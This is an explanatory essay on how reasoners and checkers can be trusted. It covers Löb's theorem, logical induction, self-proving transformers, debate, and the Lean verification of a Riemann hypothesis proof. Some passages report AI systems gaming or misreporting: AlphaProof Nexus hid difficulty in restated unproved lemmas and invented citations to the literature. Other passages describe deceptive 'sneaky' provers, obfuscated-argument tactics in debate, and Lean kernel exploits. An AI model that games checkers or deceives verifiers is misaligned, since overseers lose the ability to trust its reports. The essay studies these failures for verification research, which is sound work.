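Gödel's theorem also affects a reasoner that has to rely on its own earlier work. A program that proves theorems in T might delete the proofs to save memory and keep only a log of what it proved. To infer φ from a log entry recording that it proved φ, the program needs the principle "if T proves φ, then φ". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines a theory as trusting itself about φ if it proves this principle for φ.

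Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves the principle only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. In the usual notation, □X is the arithmetical sentence "T proves X". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three conditions that the theorem needs, which standard theories such as Peano arithmetic meet:

- If T proves X, then T proves □X.
- T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y.
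- T proves that □X implies □□X.

Gödel's numbering also provides a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ holds if T proves it.

1. By the choice of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. The first two conditions then give □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. The third condition gives □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. T also proves □φ → φ, by assumption, so T proves □L → φ.
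5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L and, by the first condition, □L.
6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(T), and Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If φ is a false conjecture, a theory that proved □φ → φ would also prove φ.

The program with the log may be safe in practice. If T is consistent and the log is accurate, φ is a theorem. T can even justify its own axioms finitely many at a time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that standard set theory proves that any finite selection of its own axioms is consistent, and a single derivation uses only finitely many. But T cannot prove that the policy is safe in general. Restricting the reasoner to short proofs doesn't automatically help, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) establishes a version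 of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

The problem is worse for many standard logics of knowledge and belief. In the systems S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true, so □φ → φ is an axiom for every φ. In KD45, a logic of belief, the agent never believes a contradiction, so the same formula holds for φ = "0 = 1". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that these logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L, and it proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

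Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to programs that design other programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a program takes an action only after proving in the formal system T that the action is safe, and is designing a successor that follows the same rule. The first program can inspect the successor's design and prove "if the successor takes this action, then T proves that the action is safe". To conclude that the action is safe, it must also prove in T that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if it can already prove the action safe. But a better successor is useful because it will find proofs that the first program can't.

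The first program could use a stronger theory than its successor, for instance T together with the axiom Con(T). Each generation would then have a weaker theory than the one before, until the theory could not be weakened further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite chain of theories that avoids this. The nth theory trusts the next one on the condition that n does not encode a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, all these conditions are true, and a theory in the chain can check any particular one. However, the first theory proves that at least one condition is false, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. It is another consistent theory that proves a false existence claim.

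*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead adds a notion of "assertible" statements to the theory. This works if the second program only draws conclusions and the first one acts on them. According to the paper, the problem becomes much harder once the second program can act by itself.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

A reasoner could also settle for being almost certain of its theory. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise a method they developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each day, the reasoner sets a price for a share in every sentence. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so the price, between $0 and $1, serves as the sentence's probability. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover lists the theorems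 of T. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition.

Let con(n) be the sentence "no derivation of a contradiction in T has n or fewer symbols". If T is consistent, each of these sentences is a theorem, because there are only finitely many derivations to examine, although examining them quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the reasoner's price for con(n) on day n kept dropping to 90 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait for the theorem prover to confirm con(n), collect 10 cents of profit and repeat this forever. So the price must approach $1. Critch's slides *Logical Induction* state that the same holds for con(f(n)) for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The reasoner therefore becomes confident in T long before any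 direct check is complete.

*Logical Induction* (2016), the long paper on the method, compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the others.

This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. The price of a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. When T is Peano arithmetic, Con(T) is such a sentence, so the reasoner approaches certainty about finite stretches of the theory but never about the whole theory. The finite stretches are what matter in practice, because any derivation that someone uses has a definite length.

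A logical inductor also trusts its own later beliefs. Roughly, its present probability for a sentence, given that it will later assign that sentence a probability above 90%, is at least about 90%. Sentences like L don't undermine this self-trust, because the reasoner can give them intermediate probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), an announcement of the result, mentions the sentence "I have probability less than 50% on the nth day". The inductor's probability for this sentence comes very close to 50% and varies around that value in a way no efficient method can predict.

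In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. Demski also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties in their successors.

The guarantees for logical inductors are weaker than a proof in two respects. Most of them describe what happens in the long run, so they don't show whether the reasoner is reliable on any given day. The reasoner's individual probabilities are also hard to explain. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the mechanism by which their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

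### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's idea to AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

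They prove that no system can have all three properties. Suppose a system A always halts and decides whether programs always halt. Consider a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G always halts, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A answered that G always halts, the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore doesn't give that answer, so G halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts, but A can't give the correct answer without making it false.

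In this simple version, anyone could also run G and watch it stop. Panigrahy and Sharan's general version covers systems that may run forever or make random choices. Its program takes possible records of A's runs as input, and running it on some of them can't show that it halts on all of them. The human proof for this version assumes that A is accurate. If A isn't, the program may run forever on some input.

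The human solution depends mainly on the assumption that A is accurate, so the theorem is not evidence of a special human ability. A second AI system built with the same assumption could solve the problem too. A mathematician is in A's position when she is given a program that runs forever if she certifies that it halts, and her colleagues can solve a problem that she can't. Panigrahy and Sharan write that they don't aim to prove human reasoning superior. They also note that a new version of A could learn the answer for G, but that there would be another program the new version couldn't solve. If A reasons by proofs, adding the axiom that its own proofs are always right doesn't help, because by Löb's theorem A would then prove every statement.

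The theorem also applies to finite tasks. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that will not halt within the limit, and people who trust A have a short proof of this. A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost as long as the limit. They also prove a version for systems that state probabilities. If the stated probability that a program halts must always be within 0.25 of the true value, A has to abstain on some program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99. Logical inductors don't contradict this, because they are calibrated only on average over many sentences. A probability of 50% for a true sentence about the reasoner's own prices would fail Panigrahy and Sharan's test.

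All these results concern specially constructed problems, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of others. The results also give no reason to doubt the answers that an accurate system does provide. For example, a program could search for a Lean proof for an hour and answer "always halts" only if the kernel accepts one. If Lean is sound, the program will find no proof for its own version of G, and after an hour it will answer "don't know".

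## A transformer that proves its answers to a checker

A program that answers only when Lean accepts its proof is an example of what Amit and colleagues call a self-proving model. Such a model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed checking program that the answer is correct. Amit and colleagues tried the idea on a much easier problem than halting, training a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and supply a certificate with it.

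### The check on 212 and 159

Given 212 and 159, the transformer should output their greatest common divisor, 53, followed by the whole numbers 1 and −1. The checker confirms that 53 divides both inputs (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53) and that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

As with the certificate for 8051 and 194, the equation rules out a larger common divisor, which would also have to divide 53.

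Suppose the transformer answers 1 instead. That is a common divisor, but the checker also requires whole numbers a and b with 212a + 159b = 1. None exist, because 212a and 159b are both multiples of 53. The checker rejects any wrong answer to any such question. The first test rules out answers that are too large, and the second rules out positive answers that are too small, because a sum of multiples of two numbers is always a multiple of their greatest common divisor.

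This argument doesn't rely on the transformer, so it would hold even if someone had tampered with the weights, provided the checker carries out both tests. A checker that didn't test divisibility would accept the wrong answer 106, because 106 = 2 × 212 − 2 × 159. LEDA's checker had a similar flaw in that it didn't test whether edges belonged to the graph.

### Learning to supply the certificate

The network had 6.3 million weights, which is tiny for a language model, and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 210, in which 212 has the digits 1 and 2, because earlier research had found that transformers learn this task better in a base with many prime factors. They tried three ways of teaching the network to prove its answers:

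- Transcript Learning has the network imitate proofs that the checker accepts. Euclid's algorithm supplied the answers and certificates for about ten million pairs of numbers.
- Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) has the network write its own answers and certificates. When the checker accepts one, training adjusts the weights to make that output more likely. Rejected attempts change nothing, so the network must already succeed some of the time, and Amit and colleagues started it off with Transcript Learning.
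- Annotated Transcript Learning adds intermediate steps to the examples. For 46 and 39, Euclid's algorithm goes through the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, and ends with −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The network learns to write out some of these steps before the certificate, and a simple program removes them before the checker sees the result.

They then tested each network on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
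|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None supplied |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. RLVF needed worked proofs only to get started, but it was slow. Its single run took more than a month, while the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each.

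After plain Transcript Learning, the network answered 98.8% of the pairs correctly but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Since the checker never accepts a wrong answer, about 38.5% of the answers were correct but unproved. A rejection was therefore very weak evidence of a mistake, because roughly 97% of the rejected answers were right.

Amit and colleagues also tested whether the annotated networks were only carrying out Euclid's algorithm in writing. A network that did only that could not prove its answer for a pair that needs more steps than the annotations contain. Every network proved more answers than this limit allows, so each had learned something more. Neither the experiment nor the certificate shows what that was, since 1 and −1 are the right numbers for 212 and 159 however the network found them.

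The 96% in the last row, like the 90% benchmark score of the student's language model, is only an average. It covers pairs chosen the same way as the training pairs, and the network might fail every time on twenty-digit numbers. The checker would then reject many more answers, but it still wouldn't accept a wrong one. Someone whose answer fails the check can ask again or use another method.

Most questions have no such checker. Amit and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods require training a separate network for each task.

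### Checking with random questions

The certificate for 53 is a single message, which the checker verifies without querying the prover. In a general interactive proof, the checker can send the prover questions chosen at random. This can greatly reduce the computation needed for checking, but it introduces a small chance of error.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows why random choices help. Someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each a table with n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' checker instead picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications.

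Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a product C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects the claim. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the checker accepts the wrong claim. The checker catches the error with two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1).

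A correct claim always passes, and at least half of all lists expose a wrong one. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The ith number in (AB − C)r is d times the jth number in r, plus a sum that doesn't involve the jth number. Changing the jth number from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can't be zero in both cases. With a fresh random list each round, a wrong claim passes k rounds with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. With n = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product.

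The prover must not know the lists in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put its errors in the second column, where the check would miss them. The bound applies to each wrong claim separately, so someone who keeps submitting wrong matrices will eventually get one accepted. If a source is always wrong, every claim the checker accepts from it is false. With the certificate for greatest common divisors, the checker never accepts a false claim, because the probability of error is zero.

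*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes the general form as a dialogue in which the verifier sends a series of challenges, the prover responds to each, and the verifier finally accepts or rejects. A colour-blind checker can use such a dialogue to test the claim that two pens have different colours. He hides the pens behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks which is which. If the pens are identical, the prover can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of getting twenty replies right. Twenty correct replies therefore convince the checker that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

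Amit and colleagues point out that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial space). But for the hardest of these problems, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing time.

### Training against Lean

RLVF trains the model on feedback from the checker, and this works with any automatic checker. Amit and colleagues report that a close variant, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has since become widely used for training large language models.

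*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses Lean as its checker. AlphaProof learns from millions of problems that another model translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Even a mistranslated problem can provide useful practice, because Lean can still check a proof of the formal statement. A Lean proof proceeds by tactics, commands that replace the statement to be proved with simpler ones until none are left. AlphaProof treats this as a game, using a learning method from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. A language model suggests tactics, a search tries combinations of them, and training reinforces the choices that led to a complete proof. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before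 it returns to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that this was silver-medal level, one point short of gold.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system for attempting unsolved problems. A general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the proofs and can call AlphaProof for help. The user supplies a theorem in Lean with "sorry", a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts, in place of the proof. The model tries to replace the placeholder and uses Lean's error messages in its next attempt. Lean's verdicts guide the search here, whereas in AlphaProof's training they also changed the network's weights.

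Lean's yes or no doesn't show how close a failed attempt came, so the full version of the system keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by plausibility, clarity and novelty.

One of its successes was problem 125 in a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Take the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on), and add a number from one list to a number from the other. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large enough N. The model proposed that they don't and divided the proof into four parts, three of which AlphaProof proved. The model then broke the remaining part into smaller lemmas, including one about powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and AlphaProof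 proved those too.

In an earlier run, the system had proved a statement with a different definition of density. Lean rightly accepted that proof, but the statement was not the one Erdős and his co-authors meant. Tsoukalas and colleagues amended the statement, and the system solved the new version too.

The system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solution, excluding the cost of searching through the other 344. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Gemini had written the Lean statements of these conjectures, so the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence, and people reviewed the statements afterwards.

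A much simpler version, with only Gemini and Lean, later solved the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. AlphaProof alone solved none of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues had picked those nine because the full system had solved them, so the comparison doesn't show which other problems the simpler version could solve.

Checking can also be an obstacle. *h1* (2026) compares a newer prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the Erdős problems and reports that all of the newer prover's attempts on problem 125 hit Lean's time limits.

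### Why acceptance doesn't reward explanation

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems in Lean, counts a solution as correct if and only if Lean's kernel accepts it and it uses no forbidden axioms. Under a reward based on this rule, a short argument that shows why a theorem is true scores the same as a proof that checks ten thousand separate cases. If the search finds the ten thousand cases first, training makes similar proofs more likely. Clarity helps only where it makes a proof easier to find, as when the model broke up the hard part of problem 125.

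Training for acceptance also encourages a system to exploit any gap between acceptance and truth. *Formal Conjectures* mentions an exploit of Lean's kernel, which its developers have since fixed. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their system often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Explicit instructions did not prevent this. The system also invented some lemmas and claimed they were known results from the literature. None of these attempts counted as a solution, because each still contained a "sorry".

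Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that a proof checker checks only the result of a search, and that whatever guided the search stays in learned weights and cannot be stated by anyone. The essay is speculative, and some of its authors work for a company that sells the memory technology it recommends, but it gives a good example. In July 2026, someone using an AI model called Fable found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. A brief calculation confirms it. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, presented this way, the counterexample looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own account of it as an exercise.

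Tao wanted to understand the counterexample, though he could know it was correct without that account. His exercise suggests that an opaque result can be made understandable. Tsoukalas and colleagues likewise report that even failed proof attempts helped their collaborating mathematicians understand a problem. Because Lean had already checked most of each attempt, the mathematicians could concentrate on the missing parts. The clarity ranking in AlphaProof Nexus may also have helped, but it came from another language model and didn't involve Lean.

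### Arguments in ordinary language

Most arguments have no Lean version, so the checker has to be a person or another model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes self-proving models, which rely on hand-designed checkers, from systems in which the checker is a trained network. A trained checker has no proof of soundness, but researchers hope to make it hard to fool in practice.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, made an early attempt with school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder to check. Their remedy was a game in repeated rounds:

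1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model learns to play two roles. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepts.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the new solutions, and the next round begins.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used only the small verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions.

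So the game produced clearer solutions and also a more effective deceiver. A user who doesn't know which prover wrote a solution can't trust it just because it is clear. The verifier's improvement is also much weaker than soundness, because it may not extend to provers not used in its training. The game also needs known answers, because without them nobody could tell which solutions should earn the sneaky prover's reward. Known answers are available for school problems but often not for the problems people most need help checking.

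Debate, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2018, is meant for those problems. One model, A, defends an answer to a judge who couldn't check the whole argument, and a second model, B, looks for a flaw. In the recursive version that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses, A breaks its claim into smaller claims and B picks one to challenge. A must then break up that claim, and the process repeats until the judge can check what remains. If A's claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims must be false, and B wins by challenging a false one at each step.

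But B may be unable to find them. Suppose A claims that 8051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so A divides that range into three and claims that there is no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59 and none from 60 to 89. Only the last claim is false, because 83 is a factor. B can tell that 8051 isn't prime without finding 83. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8051 were prime, 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8051, but it leaves 2274. B can also find the factor of a number this small, but if the number had several hundred digits, B might have no practical way to do so, even though it could still do the remainder test. If B then picks a range at random, it will probably pick a true claim and lose.

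Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument contains a false step that neither debater can find. A dishonest debater can use this tactic with little effort, because it works without knowing where the false step is. For prime numbers, the judge could just accept the remainder test, but many questions have no such shortcut.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* responds by having B estimate the probability of each smaller claim instead of picking out the false one. A gains by showing that an estimate is wrong. In the example with a very large number, suppose A divides the possible factors into q ranges and B can't tell which one contains the factor. B can give each range a probability of about 1/q of containing it. These probabilities add up to one expected factor, so B doesn't have to concede that the number is prime. If A can't tell the ranges apart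 either, it can't expect to gain by disputing the estimates.

This protection depends on limits to A's computing power, whereas the checker for greatest common divisors is safe against a prover with unlimited power. The protocol also assumes that the honest side has a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. Long chains of reasoning can easily fail this condition. If an argument needs all of its thousand steps to be right, and B gives each step an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right.

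## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof can have millions of steps and still be reliable, as long as the checker tests each one correctly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known open problem in mathematics for more than a century. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. No person has read it from beginning to end, so its reliability depends entirely on the checker.

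### What Alpöge published

The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge added a four-page note but no conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he thought a written version would be unreadable and described a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. He later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

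Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which can be found from its derivatives. For example, x² vanishes twice at 0 because both it and its derivative, 2x, are 0 there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations called theta lifts. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge crediting Claude with the idea that a sum over the numbers up to X needs a chain of length √X.

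He doesn't claim to understand all of this. In a footnote, he wrote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Mint (2026) quotes him as saying he published "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He referred anyone with doubts to the Lean code.

### What the hypothesis states

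The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …) × (1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …) × (1 + 1/5ˢ + 1/25ˢ + …) × …

Multiplying out the brackets gives the term for every whole number exactly once. The term 1/12ˢ, for instance, comes from 1/4ˢ in the first bracket and 1/3ˢ in the second, because 12 = 4 × 3 is the only way to write 12 as a product of powers of different primes. This is how a sum over all whole numbers can contain information about the primes.

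The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number s except 1, including values for which the sum does not converge. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The first of them is about 1/2 + 14.13i.

The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, and adding up these densities gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) uses the example of a trillion, where the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes. Counting the primes showed that this is off by only 38,262. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is always below (√x · ln x) / (8π) once x is at least 2,657. This limit is about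 1.1 million for a trillion, and it also applies to numbers so large that nobody will ever count the primes below them.

Alpöge's library also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are variants of the zeta function. One of them, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the result does not automatically extend to wider classes of functions.

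### How a proof becomes a term

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) briefly explains how Lean represents proofs. Every expression, or term, has a type. The number ρ might have the type "real number". Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is a term of that type, so a proof h of ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1". To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out its type and compares it with the statement.

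Take the statement "if A and B, then B and A". In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of "if X, then Y" is a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y. The proof is therefore the function

h ↦ (second part of h, first part of h).

The kernel assigns h the type "A and B". The second part of h then has type B and the first has type A, so the new pair has type "B and A". The whole function has type "if A and B, then B and A", which matches the statement. If the function did not swap the two parts, it would have type "if A and B, then A and B", and the kernel would reject it. A proof about all whole numbers is also a function, which takes a number n and returns a proof for n.

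People and AI models seldom write such terms themselves. They write tactics, which a large program called the elaborator turns into a term. An error in the elaborator does no harm by itself, because the kernel rejects the faulty term, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Users can also export the terms to a plain data file and run a different checker on it. For Alpöge's proof, this file is more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

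### The four criteria

On 12 November, eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be verified in Lean. Is the statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, answered these questions for Alpöge's proof in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家 (2026) reproduces, and declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks.

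The statement comes from Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. In words, it reads: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathlib gives ζ(1) a conventional value, as it does for derivatives that don't exist, and excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis. The formal statement is older than the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to suit themselves.

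Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of the wording, because an accidentally weakened statement would probably not imply them.

Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file. An independent build on a machine with no network connection reproduced it byte for byte, according to ENTER.CO. But compiling is a weak test by itself. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for checking Lean proofs, points out that Lean lets users define new notation, tactics and axioms, so a file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. For example, someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

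A valid proof might still prove the wrong statement, for example if its author defined a simpler function and called it the zeta function. To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is identical to the one in that file. Sutherland ran the comparison on five theorems, including versions of the generalised hypothesis.

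To answer the last question, several programs checked the exported proof. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in Rust, accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, accepted all 175,187 modules, but five modules first reached a limit on the number of computing steps, and Sutherland had to raise the limit and rerun them.

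The records differ on whether Lean's official kernel finished checking the full export. The joint statement includes it among the programs that had checked the export, but Sutherland's log still listed that run as unfinished on 22 November. This discrepancy matters little because the kernel had already accepted every module separately.

### What the checks still rely on

The trusted base includes the checkers, the axioms, the logic the checkers implement, the definitions in the statement, and the compilers and computers that run everything. Most of these have gone wrong before, in Lean or in similar software.

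Lean's kernel had a serious bug earlier in 2026. The developers explained, in a passage skybrian quotes, that certain definitions made the kernel build an auxiliary type, and that some parameters disappeared from this type before the kernel had checked them. A badly formed term there led to a proof of False, which has no legitimate proof and implies every other statement. The elaborator would have caught the bad term, but an author could bypass the elaborator by sending the definition straight to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

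Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is generally reasonable, but a week-old version of nanoda had passed the same faulty proof. Programmers who implement the same rules can overlook the same case, so two acceptances are weaker evidence than two independent tests would be. Understanding AI writes that Alpöge's proof could only be wrong if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is more likely than it sounds, although more checkers took part this time and all of them would have to fail on the same file. The claim also leaves out the possibility of a mistake in the statement being proved.

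Extra axioms are easier to detect, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) derives the theorem in a few lines using native_decide, a Lean option that accepts the result of a compiled program without having the kernel repeat the calculation. The proof uses a function that cuts pieces out of text. By its definition in Lean, the function returned an empty piece when asked for a position far beyond the end, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This made an empty text equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's last theorem was derived from that contradiction. Lean accepted the proof, but the proof's list of axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled calculation.

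*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a similar proof of False, which came from a compiled program that no longer matched its definition. The paper's main proof uses compiled programs because they run a hundred to a thousand times faster than the kernel, and a second version of the proof runs every calculation in the kernel.

Sutherland found that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes statements that imply each other equal. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, just as 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock are the same on a 12-hour clock. The third lets them choose an element from any nonempty collection.

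Lean files can also run programs while they compile. *AXLE* warns that such a program could insert a theorem the kernel hasn't checked. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", Lean's reference manual recommends building the proof in a sandbox, exporting it, and checking the export outside it. An export contains only data, so it can't interfere with the checker. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), which used comparator on its own results, adds that comparator's guarantee against a deliberately deceptive proof requires a clean build. Its authors had reused files they compiled earlier outside the sandbox. Building Alpöge's proof on the isolated machine deals with this problem.

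Finally, the logic itself could be inconsistent. If it were, a checker could implement it perfectly and still accept a false theorem. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, each come with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. These guarantees assume set theory, and Gödel's second theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so the assumption adds little risk for them.

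### What a correctness proof for a checker leaves out

A verified checker can fail in the unverified code around its verified part. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) reports detailed evidence of this from a different group of tools. He had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers. Philipp reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code.

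A typical solver looks for a way to make a list of conditions true. If it finds one, anyone can test it. If it answers that there is none, the user needs a certificate. Philipp gives a small example with four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

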